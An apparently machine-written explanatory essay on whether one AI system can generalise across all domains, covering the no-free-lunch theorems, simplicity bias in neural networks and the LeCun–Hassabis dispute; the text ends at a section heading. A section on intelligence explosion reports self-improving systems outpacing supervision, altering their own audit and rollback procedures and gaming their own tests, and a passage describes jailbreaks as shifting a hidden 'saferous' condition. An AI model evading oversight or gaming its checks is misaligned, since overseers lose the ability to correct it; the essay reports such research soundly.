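# Can a single AI system generalise across all domains without loss?

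## What would it mean for one AI system to generalise across all domains without loss?

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For most of its history, engineers built a separate program for each job, such as reading handwritten postcodes or playing chess. A single large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can translate, write software, do mathematics and draft contracts. The companies that build these models talk about reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that usually means an AI able to do most of what people can do.

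Some researchers hold that no single system can do well everywhere. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that every learning method does equally well when its performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. A few also infer that AI can never outpace people, so people will always be needed. Others expect AI to take over the work of improving AI and to outpace people across most domains fairly soon, whatever the theorems rule out. Which view is right depends on what "all domains" and "without loss" mean, and both phrases have several meanings.

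### Domains and three kinds of loss

A domain is a family of related tasks, such as protein design, driving or contract law. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines a task as an environment in which the system acts, paired with a rule that scores what happens. A specialist is a system built for a single domain, and a generalist is one built for many. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A driving system that handles an unfamiliar street generalises within its domain. To generalise across all domains, the same system would also have to handle unfamiliar proteins, unfamiliar contracts and new cases in every other domain.

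"Loss" has three senses in this debate. Suppose a woman forecasts whether it will rain in her village tomorrow by always predicting the same weather as today.

**Offset** is doing better than chance on some possible problems and therefore worse than chance on others. Suppose the forecaster scores a point on each of ten days when the weather is the same as the day before. If rain and sunshine come in spells, she might get eight days right. But for every ten-day record on which she scores eight, there is another with a change of weather wherever the first had a repeat, and on that one she scores two. Over all 1,024 possible records she averages exactly five, the same as tossing a coin or using any other rule. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the general result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, that a learner that beats chance in some environments has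 to underperform in others. This isn't a problem for the forecaster as long as the weather where she lives comes in spells.

**Regret** is how much worse a system does on a problem than the best specialist for that problem. If a fisherman who has watched the same bay for forty years gets nine days right where she gets eight, her regret is one day in ten. Majumdar writes it as a subtraction,

Reg(τ, A; B) = Π(τ, A\*; B\*) − Π(τ, A; B),

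where Π is the score, τ the task, A the system and B its budget of computing power, memory, data and time. A\* is the best possible agent for that one task, with a budget B\* of its own. Since B\* may be larger than B, some regret may come from having less to spend and have nothing to do with being general. The choice of rival matters too. Majumdar concedes that his ideal agent is usually unattainable, and Ebtekar and colleagues would count only predictors that somebody could plausibly use. Losing to a rival who has already read next week's newspaper is no mark against a forecaster.

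A **trade-off** occurs when a system gets worse in one domain because limited capacity, data or computing power went to another. Suppose the forecaster also takes on the mountain passes and spends her evenings studying snow instead of coastal records. Her village score may fall from eight to seven, or it may rise to nine if what she learns about air pressure in the mountains helps her by the sea.

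These kinds of loss are easier to separate than people in the debate tend to acknowledge. Offset is certain for every learner, people included, but losses on problems that never turn up have no practical effect. The forecaster can have regret without any trade-off if she trails the fisherman only because he has forty years of records, and would trail him just as far had she never heard of the mountains. Finding a trade-off requires comparing a system with what it would have been without the extra domain. So "no system generalises without loss" is a theorem if loss means offset, but if loss means regret or trade-off, it is mostly a claim about particular systems that has to be tested by measuring them.

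### How much "all domains" takes in

In its widest sense, "all domains" covers every logically possible problem, which is the set that the no-free-lunch theorems average over. Almost all of these problems have no pattern, like a table of answers filled in by rolling dice. A narrower scope covers every computable problem, meaning every problem for which some program gives the right answers. A still narrower scope covers everything people can do. Another scope, everything useful, only partly overlaps with the human one. For example, software can estimate a person's age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, which is useful but beyond any unaided person.

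The restriction to computable problems excludes only tasks that no machine could do. Majumdar points out that an unrestricted class of tasks contains the halting problem, which is to decide for any given program whether it will ever stop, and no algorithm can do that. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his work on measuring intelligence, who draws a similar line. Chollet reserves "universality" for competence at any task that one could practically tackle in our universe, as distinct from the "any task at all" of the no-free-lunch theorems.

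A task distribution states which tasks a system will meet and how often. Majumdar argues that calling a system general without naming a task distribution is undefined, neither true nor false. He offers two ways to score a system against a distribution. One is its average score, and the other is the score it meets or exceeds on all but a small fraction of tasks. Suppose a system is superb in ninety of a hundred equally common domains and useless in the other ten. Its average is excellent, but its score on all but five per cent of tasks, the figure a hospital would care about, is close to zero.

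Being able to do a task is also different from being able to learn it. A newly qualified doctor can't fly an airliner but could probably learn to, so whether the doctor counts as competent in aviation depends on which ability is meant. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by which of these abilities they require, and by whether they cover all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. Loss means a poor score if the system must perform a task immediately, but it means the time and data needed to catch up if the system is allowed to learn. In the second case, a regret that is large at first may disappear as the system learns.

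### Are people general?

A public quarrel in December 2025 shows how much depends on the choice of scope. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people seem general to themselves but are highly specialised. He cited chess, which he said "we suck" at because a brain has too little memory to search the tree of possible moves as a computer does. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length.

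General intelligence usually means the ability to learn a very wide range of tasks, while universal intelligence means performing well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the tasks it is learning. But he argued that, given enough time, memory and data, a brain could in principle learn anything computable, just as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything computable. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess, he noted, but people invented both chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

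In February 2026 Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors replied in the paper on specialisation. They deny confusing the two terms and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, but argue that even if it is, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a small fraction of possible problems. Returning to chess, they ask, "Is Magnus actually any good at chess?" Magnus Carlsen is superb by human standards, but a programmer can now easily write software that beats him. They conclude that chess can't be very hard and that his reputation mainly reflects how bad people are at it.

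The chess example shows regret, because Carlsen does worse than the best specialist, a machine. It does not show a trade-off, since nobody supposes that giving up football would let him match a chess engine, or that people cannot learn chess. LeCun proposed a better example of a limit on learning in 2019, which Yampolskiy reproduces. In this thought experiment, which no one has run, a surgeon randomly and permanently scrambles the nerve fibres, about a million from each eye, that run to an infant's brain. All the information still arrives, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other children, because the visual cortex depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. Chollet gives an experimental example. People are good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but when experimenters asked for the longest route instead,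 participants did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow.

So people do have a strong inductive bias, a set of built-in assumptions that make some things easy to learn and others very hard, but that doesn't make "general" the wrong word for them. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports a reply from LeCun's critics that people can be generalists compared with a calculator without being best at everything. If "general" means good at every possible problem, nothing is general, and the word can't distinguish a person from a calculator. Hassabis's in-principle sense is too broad, because any ordinary programming language can express every computable procedure given unlimited memory, so a cheap laptop with enough storage would also qualify. The practical question is how large the regret is on tasks that people do or want done,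 with the resources a system really has.

In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun cites the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that there can never be a "completely general intelligence", but he also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Goldfeder and colleagues set the field the goal of superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. That is a very wide scope for a manifesto in favour of specialisation. LeCun's scepticism about current systems is a separate matter and concerns their design. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and said that his new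 company, AMI, would build models that learn how the physical world behaves.

### Two arguments about runaway progress

In an intelligence explosion, AI accelerates AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the process need not involve a single program rewriting its own code.

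Human oversight means that people set an AI system's goals, check its work, and can correct or stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires some of this, obliging the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The argument from limits begins with the claim that no system generalises across all domains without loss. An AI trying to improve AI would therefore keep running into tasks it does badly, and its progress would stall before it led to an intelligence explosion. Without an explosion, people would still be needed to do what the machines can't.

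Different authors supply the links. LeCun supplies only the first. He expects that "we will still be their boss" even when AI systems are better scientists than we are, but he bases this on people building these tools to serve people, not on a theorem. Majumdar comes closest to the middle link. He proves that no computable procedure, including one that a system runs on itself, can always certify correctly whether a system is general in his sense, and he concludes that self-improvement schemes which rely on such self-certification are "ill-posed". His conclusion doesn't apply to schemes in which each new model only has to pass an outside test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) supply the last link in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, where they argue that AI systems serving human purposes will always need human judgement to authorise and revise those purposes, even where machines do the routine checking.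 Their argument rests on authority, though, so it would apply even to a machine that beat people at everything. If they are right, people stay necessary even if an intelligence explosion happens.

The argument from self-improvement reaches the opposite conclusion. It holds that AI helps develop better AI, which then helps more, until AI systems outperform people in most domains. People can then no longer follow the work they are supposed to check, so oversight fails unless they arrange it beforehand. Yampolskiy reaches roughly this conclusion from LeCun's premise that people are not general. He argues that a truly general machine would therefore be far more capable than people from the start, and that an intelligence explosion would be "well beyond our capabilities to control". He derives the suddenness of the jump from his definitions, which is weak support because a definition of AGI cannot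 establish how long engineers will take to build it. The self-improvement argument also needs evidence that skill at AI research carries over to most other domains, since it might carry over quickly to mathematics and only slowly to surgery or diplomacy.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "oversight loss" for the failure of supervisors to detect, constrain or reverse harmful behaviour as a self-improving system grows more capable. One cause it gives is that capability may compound faster than people can supervise it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how later revisions may also weaken oversight itself if a system's improvement process can alter the procedures for auditing it or rolling it back. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes requiring human oversight of self-improving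 AI unless and until its developers have a strong safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Some developers are already moving away from this kind of human oversight. One of them, a startup called Recursive, embraces self-improvement and relies on automated review to catch systems that game their own tests.

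## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The argument from limits starts from the claim that no system can do well everywhere. That claim comes from the problem of induction, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume posed in 1739. Induction means drawing conclusions about unseen cases from observed ones. People infer that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far, but there would be no contradiction if it didn't. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes Hume's conclusion that we have "no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond our experience. The natural defence is that induction has worked well up to now. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this defence is circular, because it assumes that what worked before will go on working.

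In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder by pointing out that even if the future resembles the past, someone has to choose the respects in which it does. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) notes that induction can't guarantee that this choice is right either. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt Goodman's point to AI safety. Suppose a developer trains a system on safe answers, and define "saferous" to mean safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, every example was saferous as well as safe, so the examples don't show which of the two the system learned. The researchers regard most jailbreaks, tricks that make a chatbot break its rules, as ways of changing such a condition.

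### A proof by counting

The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of Hume's problem of induction, and the simplest one can be proved by counting. Suppose a problem has n possible inputs, and each input has one of k possible answers. A function assigns one answer to every input. A learner gets the correct answers for m inputs and has to predict the rest.

Each of the n − m unseen inputs could have any of the k answers, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. At any one unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible answer, because there are that many ways to assign answers to the other unseen inputs. So however a learner uses its data, its prediction at that input agrees with exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data.

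Ebtekar and colleagues work through a case in which inputs and answers are both whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Most people would say 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible answers. One that fits is

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

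where the numbers wrap round after 18 as the hours on a clock do after 12. The product is zero at all three observed inputs, so the formula matches the data perfectly, and it sends 0 to 9. A statistician who begins by treating every function as equally likely will still give each answer a probability of 1 in 19 after these observations. She would do the same after eighteen observations, with a single input left to predict.

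People prefer the first rule because it looks simpler, and that preference is an inductive bias. Standard learning theory partly supports it, because a good fit to the data is less likely to be a fluke when the learner chooses from a small family of functions. Straight-line rules form a family of only 361 functions here, against 130,321 for all the cubic formulas. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of exactly 361 functions that contains the odd cubic and excludes the simple rule, so a preference for small families doesn't determine which small family to use.

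Animals have inductive biases too. In lecture slides, Ben David (2024), who co-wrote a standard textbook on learning theory, gives the example of rats that fall ill after a meal. The rats blame the taste or smell of the food and ignore any noise they heard while eating, because they evolved to do so. A rat without this bias would have to suspect everything unusual about the meal. The bias works because bad food makes rats ill and noises generally don't.

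### Why the theorems don't favour specialists

Suppose a gardener sorts seeds into eight kinds by size (large or small), colour (dark or pale) and skin (smooth or wrinkled), and wants to know which kinds will sprout in her soil. She plants the four dark kinds. Both large ones sprout and both small ones fail. She predicts that the pale kinds will follow the same pattern, which amounts to four yes-or-no guesses about kinds she hasn't planted.

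The pale kinds could turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. One matches all four of her guesses. Four differ from her guesses in exactly one place, because any one of the four guesses could be wrong. Six differ in two places, four in three places, and one in all four.

| Guesses she gets right | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible outcomes | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Her average is two out of four, which is what she would expect from tossing coins. The count doesn't depend on what she guessed, so a neighbour who expects the small pale seeds to sprout and the large ones to fail has the same profile of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, as does every other possible learner. Learners differ only in which outcomes they do well on.

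Feedback along the way doesn't help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's porridge will be tasty, knowing how it tasted on the days before. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting them. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

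The counting gives specialised systems no advantage, although engineers often cite the theorems as a reason to build one for each problem. A botanist's program written only for seeds has the profile 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 over the pale kinds, and so does a general model that was also trained on law and chess. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, illustrate this with a graph of how well different classifiers (programs that sort things into categories) do across all possible problems. The area under each curve represents average performance, and it is the same for the general-purpose classifier as for all the others. The botanist's program may well predict real seeds better, but that would be because the botanist knows something about real seeds, and the general model would gain just as much from the same knowledge.

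### The main versions

The first theorems, proved in the 1990s, concern learning programs in general and differ in what they compare. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) showed that gains over chance in some situations are exactly offset by losses in others. In the gardener's case, one outcome gives her two more correct guesses than chance and one gives her two fewer, while four give her one more and four give her one fewer, so the total is zero.

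Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners in pairs. He showed that, loosely speaking, for any two learners, each makes fewer errors than the other on unseen cases in the same number of possible problems. For example, if the gardener and a rival disagree about two of the four pale kinds, each makes fewer errors in four of the sixteen outcomes, and they tie in the other eight.

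Wolpert applies the theorems to cross-validation, the usual way to choose between learning methods. The researcher hides part of the data, trains each candidate method on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert proved that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many problems as it loses. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he concedes that it is hard to construct a problem on which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. But he argues that nobody has yet written down the assumption about the world that justifies preferring cross-validation.

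*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) extended the idea to search, in which a program tries options one at a time to find the best, such as the cheapest route for a delivery van. It showed that, averaged over every possible way of scoring the options, all search methods, including random choice, do equally well after the same number of distinct tries. A method that always moves towards better options finds the best one no sooner, on average, than a method that always moves towards worse ones. The comparison leaves out repeated tries and computing time, so a method is not penalised for either.

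The search theorem also holds for some much smaller sets of problems. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be in any of five boxes. Whatever order a searcher opens them in, she finds the coin after opening three boxes on average. The five possible locations form a set of five problems, and moving the coin to another box always gives another problem in the set. Such a set is called closed under permutation, which means that rearranging which option has which value never produces a problem outside the set. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, state that all search methods have equal average performance over an evenly weighted set of problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

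If people never hide coins in the fifth box, the condition fails and the order matters. A searcher who opens the fifth box last needs 2.5 boxes on average, while one who opens it first needs 3.5. Igel and Toussaint report that sets meeting the condition are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that practical problems are unlikely to form one. Delivery-route problems don't meet the condition, because swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes a route's length only a little. Shuffling the lengths among the routes at random would leave lengths that don't correspond to any map. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, starts from the same condition to study when the even average stops reflecting benchmark results.

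The version in most textbooks is about a single bad case instead of an average. It comes from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, and *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) puts their proof into a form that a computer can check. It concerns yes-or-no problems in which the learner sees examples of no more than half the possible inputs. For every learner, there is such a problem on which its expected error is at least a quarter but some other learner makes no errors.

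The proof builds on the counting argument. If a learner has not seen at least half of a set of equally common inputs, then, averaged over all possible tables of answers, it gets half of the unseen inputs wrong. Its average error over the whole set is therefore at least a quarter, even if it remembers every answer it saw. On at least one table, its error must be at least as high as this average. A rival that ignores the data and always gives the answers in that table makes no errors there, but it would fail badly on most other tables.

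This worst-case version still allows some learners to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe worst-case results from Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) about programs that predict endless sequences of zeros and ones. Under several definitions of success, for every such program there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more. So no program is best, but a program can be improved to succeed on more sequences without failing on any where it used to succeed, which is close to what people mean by becoming more general without loss.

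### Why experience can't supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies unchanged to meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a learner gets its bias from experience by bringing assumptions that have tended to work on earlier problems to the next one. If every possible function is given a number, a series of problems is itself a function, which takes a problem's position in the series and returns the number of the correct function for that problem. The problems already solved are the data, and the next problem is an unseen input.

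In the gardener's case there are 256 possible tables for the eight kinds of seed. Suppose she has worked in a hundred gardens, and in all of them large seeds sprouted and small ones failed. Among all possible series of gardens that begin this way, each of the 256 tables comes next equally often, so the reverse pattern follows as often as the familiar one.

Wolpert makes the same argument about two professors who design search methods. Professor Smith's methods have usually beaten Professor Jones's. Without an assumption about the world, that record gives no reason to expect Smith's methods to keep doing better, even if Jones has been searching at random.

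Evolution seems to have produced good learners from microbes that knew nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether it offers a way around the theorems. The model has an infinite population of creatures, each wired from birth to compute one function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Every day the creatures receive a number, and only those that return the same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so all the survivors handle those three correctly. On the fourth day, they receive a new number.

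If the original population had equal shares of every possible function, the survivors split evenly over the 19 answers, so only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day. Three days of selection have made them no better prepared for a new number than their ancestors were. More would survive if simple functions had been more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution began with a similar bias towards simplicity, because molecules form simple arrangements more readily than complicated ones. In their view, selection can strengthen an existing bias but cannot create the first one.

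Checking one's assumptions doesn't end the regress either. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* notes that any procedure for deciding whether a set of assumptions is adequate "is itself a procedure". Experience can still be an excellent guide if the world is regular in the right way. Goldblum and colleagues argue that it is, because real data are far more compressible than random data, but their evidence for this also comes from past experience.

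### What the theorems assume

All the results about averages weight the possible problems evenly, or at least symmetrically. Wolpert and Macready express a method's expected score as a sum over every possible problem f:

expected score = Σ P(f) × (the method's score on f),

where P(f) is the probability of meeting that problem. If P(f) is the same for every problem, the sum comes out the same for every method. Otherwise it depends on how well the method's strengths line up with the problems that are likely. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research on it have produced methods that suit the kinds of map researchers care about.

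Critics quickly objected to the even weighting. Rao, Gordon and Spears accepted in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995) that Schaffer's law is true, but argued that it is relevant "only in a uniformly random universe". For the gardener, even weighting means that each pale kind has a 50% chance of sprouting, whatever the dark ones did. All learners do equally well there because there is nothing to learn.

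Wolpert replies that he uses the even average as a mathematical tool and doesn't believe the world is like that. He also argues that critics can't just point out that real problems are unevenly distributed. There are many possible uneven distributions, and averaging evenly over all of them makes every method equal again. To justify a method, one has to know how the real distribution is uneven and build that knowledge into the method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the burden of proof on Wolpert. They answer that he has only moved the assumption of evenness from problems to distributions of problems, and that nobody has given a reason to weight those evenly either.

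Wolpert is right that pure logic cannot show one learner to be better than another. But anyone who cites the theorems as a limit on what AI will achieve needs the stronger claim that all possible problems are about equally likely to occur in the world, and Wolpert doesn't make that claim. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions that the user chooses for the task. One can then prove that such a method makes good use of whatever assumptions it is given. The theorems rule out a method that does well regardless of the assumptions and the world it is used in.

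The results about averages also cover only unseen cases. A gardener who remembers the four kinds she planted gets those right and averages two of the other four, for six out of eight, while one who forgets everything averages four. Wolpert leaves out the seen cases because he wants to measure generalisation rather than memory, but much useful work consists of answering questions that somebody has answered before. A system that has read more will do better on those, and the theorems give no reason to expect it to do worse on others as a result.

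The equality also depends on how errors are scored. It holds when a guess is either right or wrong, but it can fail when near misses count for something. If the answer is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10 and the penalty is the square of the error, the average penalty is 10 for always guessing 5 and 35 for always guessing 0. Methods with equal averages can also carry different risks. Wolpert and Macready point out that one search method might beat another by a wide margin on some problems and lose only narrowly on many others. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid losing badly would have a reason to prefer the first method, even with every problem weighted equally.

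The theorems prove loss in the sense of offset for every learner, however narrow. The textbook version also implies regret on at least one possible problem, but the rival in that case has the answers built in. None of the versions proves a trade-off, because the counting does not depend on the learner's memory, its computing power or the number of domains it serves. A program that has only dealt with seeds averages two out of four on the pale kinds, and it would still average two with an infinitely large computer.

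## Can one learner still do well on the problems the real world poses?

The no-free-lunch theorems allow for a learner that fails only on problems nobody ever meets. One learner could do this across many domains only if real problems shared some feature and the learner favoured that feature before it saw any data. The main candidate for this feature is simplicity, which mathematicians defined exactly in the 1960s.

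### Why most possible data has no pattern

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. So do the first million binary digits of pi, even though they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there is usually no shorter way to reproduce it than to copy it out.

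Counting the programs shows why. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of 1,000 tosses. Programs are also strings of bits, and fewer than 2⁹⁹¹ of them are at most 990 bits long. Each program prints at most one record, so fewer than one record in 512 has a program that saves at least ten bits. Fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ (a thirty-digit number) has a program that saves at least 100 bits.

No algorithm can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but the size of a compressed file plus the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, a common compression program, to shrink a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.4 gigabytes. After they randomly shuffled the data, bzip2 shrank the reviews only to 837 megabytes and the speech to 9.7 gigabytes, so some of the original saving came from patterns in the data rather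 than a wasteful file format. A dataset picked uniformly at random from all those of the same size as the reviews would have less than a one in 10 to the power of 1,292,913,987 chance of compressing as far as they did. Almost all the data in the no-free-lunch theorems' even average is unlike these collections.

### Predicting and compressing

Goldblum and colleagues began the modern reply to the theorems with a paper they posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They argue that real data is simple and that neural networks favour simple patterns, so one kind of network can do well in many domains. (A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting a large number of numerical settings. Most modern AI systems are neural networks.)

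The argument relies on a link between prediction and compression. Suppose a librarian wants to store the correct labels for 50,000 photographs, each in one of ten classes. Without a classifier, she needs about 3.3 bits per label, or 166,000 bits in all. If she has a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 90% every time, she can use a code that needs about 0.15 bits per label, or 7,600 bits. She also has to store the classifier, but its size stays fixed as the number of photographs grows, so with enough photographs the classifier and the coded labels together take up less space than the labels stored without it.

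Random labels can't be compressed, so no classifier of moderate size can predict them. Goldblum and colleagues turned this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If n items have labels drawn at random from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average cost per label of at least

log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n bits,

where K(p) is the complexity of the classifier and c is a small constant. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier with a complexity of 10,000 bits can't get the cost below about 0.99 bits per label, when pure guessing costs 1 bit. Wolpert's version covers only unseen cases, but this one also covers labels the classifier has already seen. A classifier can beat it only by being long enough to contain the answers.

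Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. The researchers trained networks on image collections and on tables of data from several fields, then compressed the networks. For most of the datasets, the compressed network and code together took far less space than the plain labels, so the theorem doesn't stop anyone from learning those labels.

### Do neural networks favour simple patterns?

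Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a network's bias is useful outside the domain it was designed for by training image networks on tables. These were convolutional networks, designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. The tables covered subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each column became one pixel and blank pixels filled the rest of the image, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still learned to predict the labels well.

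The researchers then worked out how much worse a network could do on new rows than on the rows it had trained on. Their guarantee allows a gap of

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the compressed network in bits, n is the number of training rows, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a network that compresses to 16,000 bits, with δ at 1%, the gap is at most 24 percentage points with 100,000 rows and 7 points with a million. Nothing in the formula depends on what the data is about. In the experiments the guaranteed error came close to the error the researchers measured, so the networks' simplicity accounts for most of their success on tables.

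Like the infant in LeCun's thought experiment, these networks had to work without the layout they were built for. The results show that a network with a bias meant for pictures can still do much better than chance on other kinds of data, but they don't measure the regret, which is how far the networks fell short of the best methods for tables.

Language models gave more direct evidence. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from 0, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

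GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random settings and no training. They had it generate a million sequences of ten zeros and ones, with fresh random settings each time. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest piece that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple sequences again came up exponentially more often. Untrained networks could also guess the next digit of a simple sequence better than chance. Their accuracy over all 1,024 sequences has to average exactly one half, so worse guesses on complicated sequences offset the better guesses on simple ones.

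The untrained preference is weak on average, though. In a further test with sequences of 100 digits, the mean complexity was 98.4 for evenly random sequences and 98.0 for untrained networks. For trained GPT-2 models, from smallest to largest, it was 61, 48 and 46. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between 98.4 and 98.0 can't be due to chance, but most of the preference in the trained models came from training. The small untrained preference still matters because a learner can't get its first bias from experience. Untrained networks already have a bias that training can build on, and it is in the right direction.

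### The cost of choosing a model

Goldblum and colleagues argue that even if each problem needs its own model, a program rather than an expert could choose it by cross-validation. Suppose the program tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best one. They calculate that, with more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. Their figure is conservative, since putting the same numbers into their formula gives about 2.4 points. For a single model chosen in advance, the formula gives 1.1 points. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

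The guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same source as the held-back ones. Under that assumption, it holds even for random yes-or-no labels, but it is useless in that case because all 100 million models would have a true error of about 50%. The program would correctly report that the model it selected was hardly better than guessing. Selecting among models helps only when at least one of them has a bias that suits the data.

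The researchers also tested the common belief that small datasets need small models and large datasets need large ones. They averaged the outputs of a small image network, GoogLeNet, and a large one, ViT-B/16, and penalised the large network's share of the average. The combined learner therefore relied on the small network unless the large one fit the data better by enough to outweigh the penalty. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are fairly small image datasets, and ImageNet is a large one.

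| Correct answers (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Combination | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and had a regret of about three points on CIFAR-100. When Swin-B, another large network, replaced ViT-B/16, the regret was less than half a point on every collection. But the combination runs both networks, so it uses more computing power than either alone. The researchers also trained it separately for each collection. The result supports using one learning method for many problems, but it doesn't test whether a single trained system can handle them all at once.

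Goldblum and colleagues describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and accept that nobody can prove mathematically what real data is like. In the later paper *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues gave small networks random settings and looked at which yes-or-no functions they computed. As Sterkenburg (2026) reports in *Solomonoff induction*, simple functions were far more likely, and the choice of random settings made little difference. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a partial explanation: a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute.

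Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, proved a limit on the gap between training error and error on new data. It holds for models of any size, provided that the order of the training examples doesn't affect what the model learns. The limit depends on how unevenly the data source spreads its probability over possible examples, which they measure with Rényi entropy. The exponential of this entropy is 1,000 for a source with 1,000 equally likely examples, and lower if some of those examples are likelier than others. They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven sources, in which successful learning requires about as many examples as this exponential. Photographs and long documents rarely repeat exactly, so the number required for them is very large, and unevenness alone can't guarantee much.

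### Solomonoff induction

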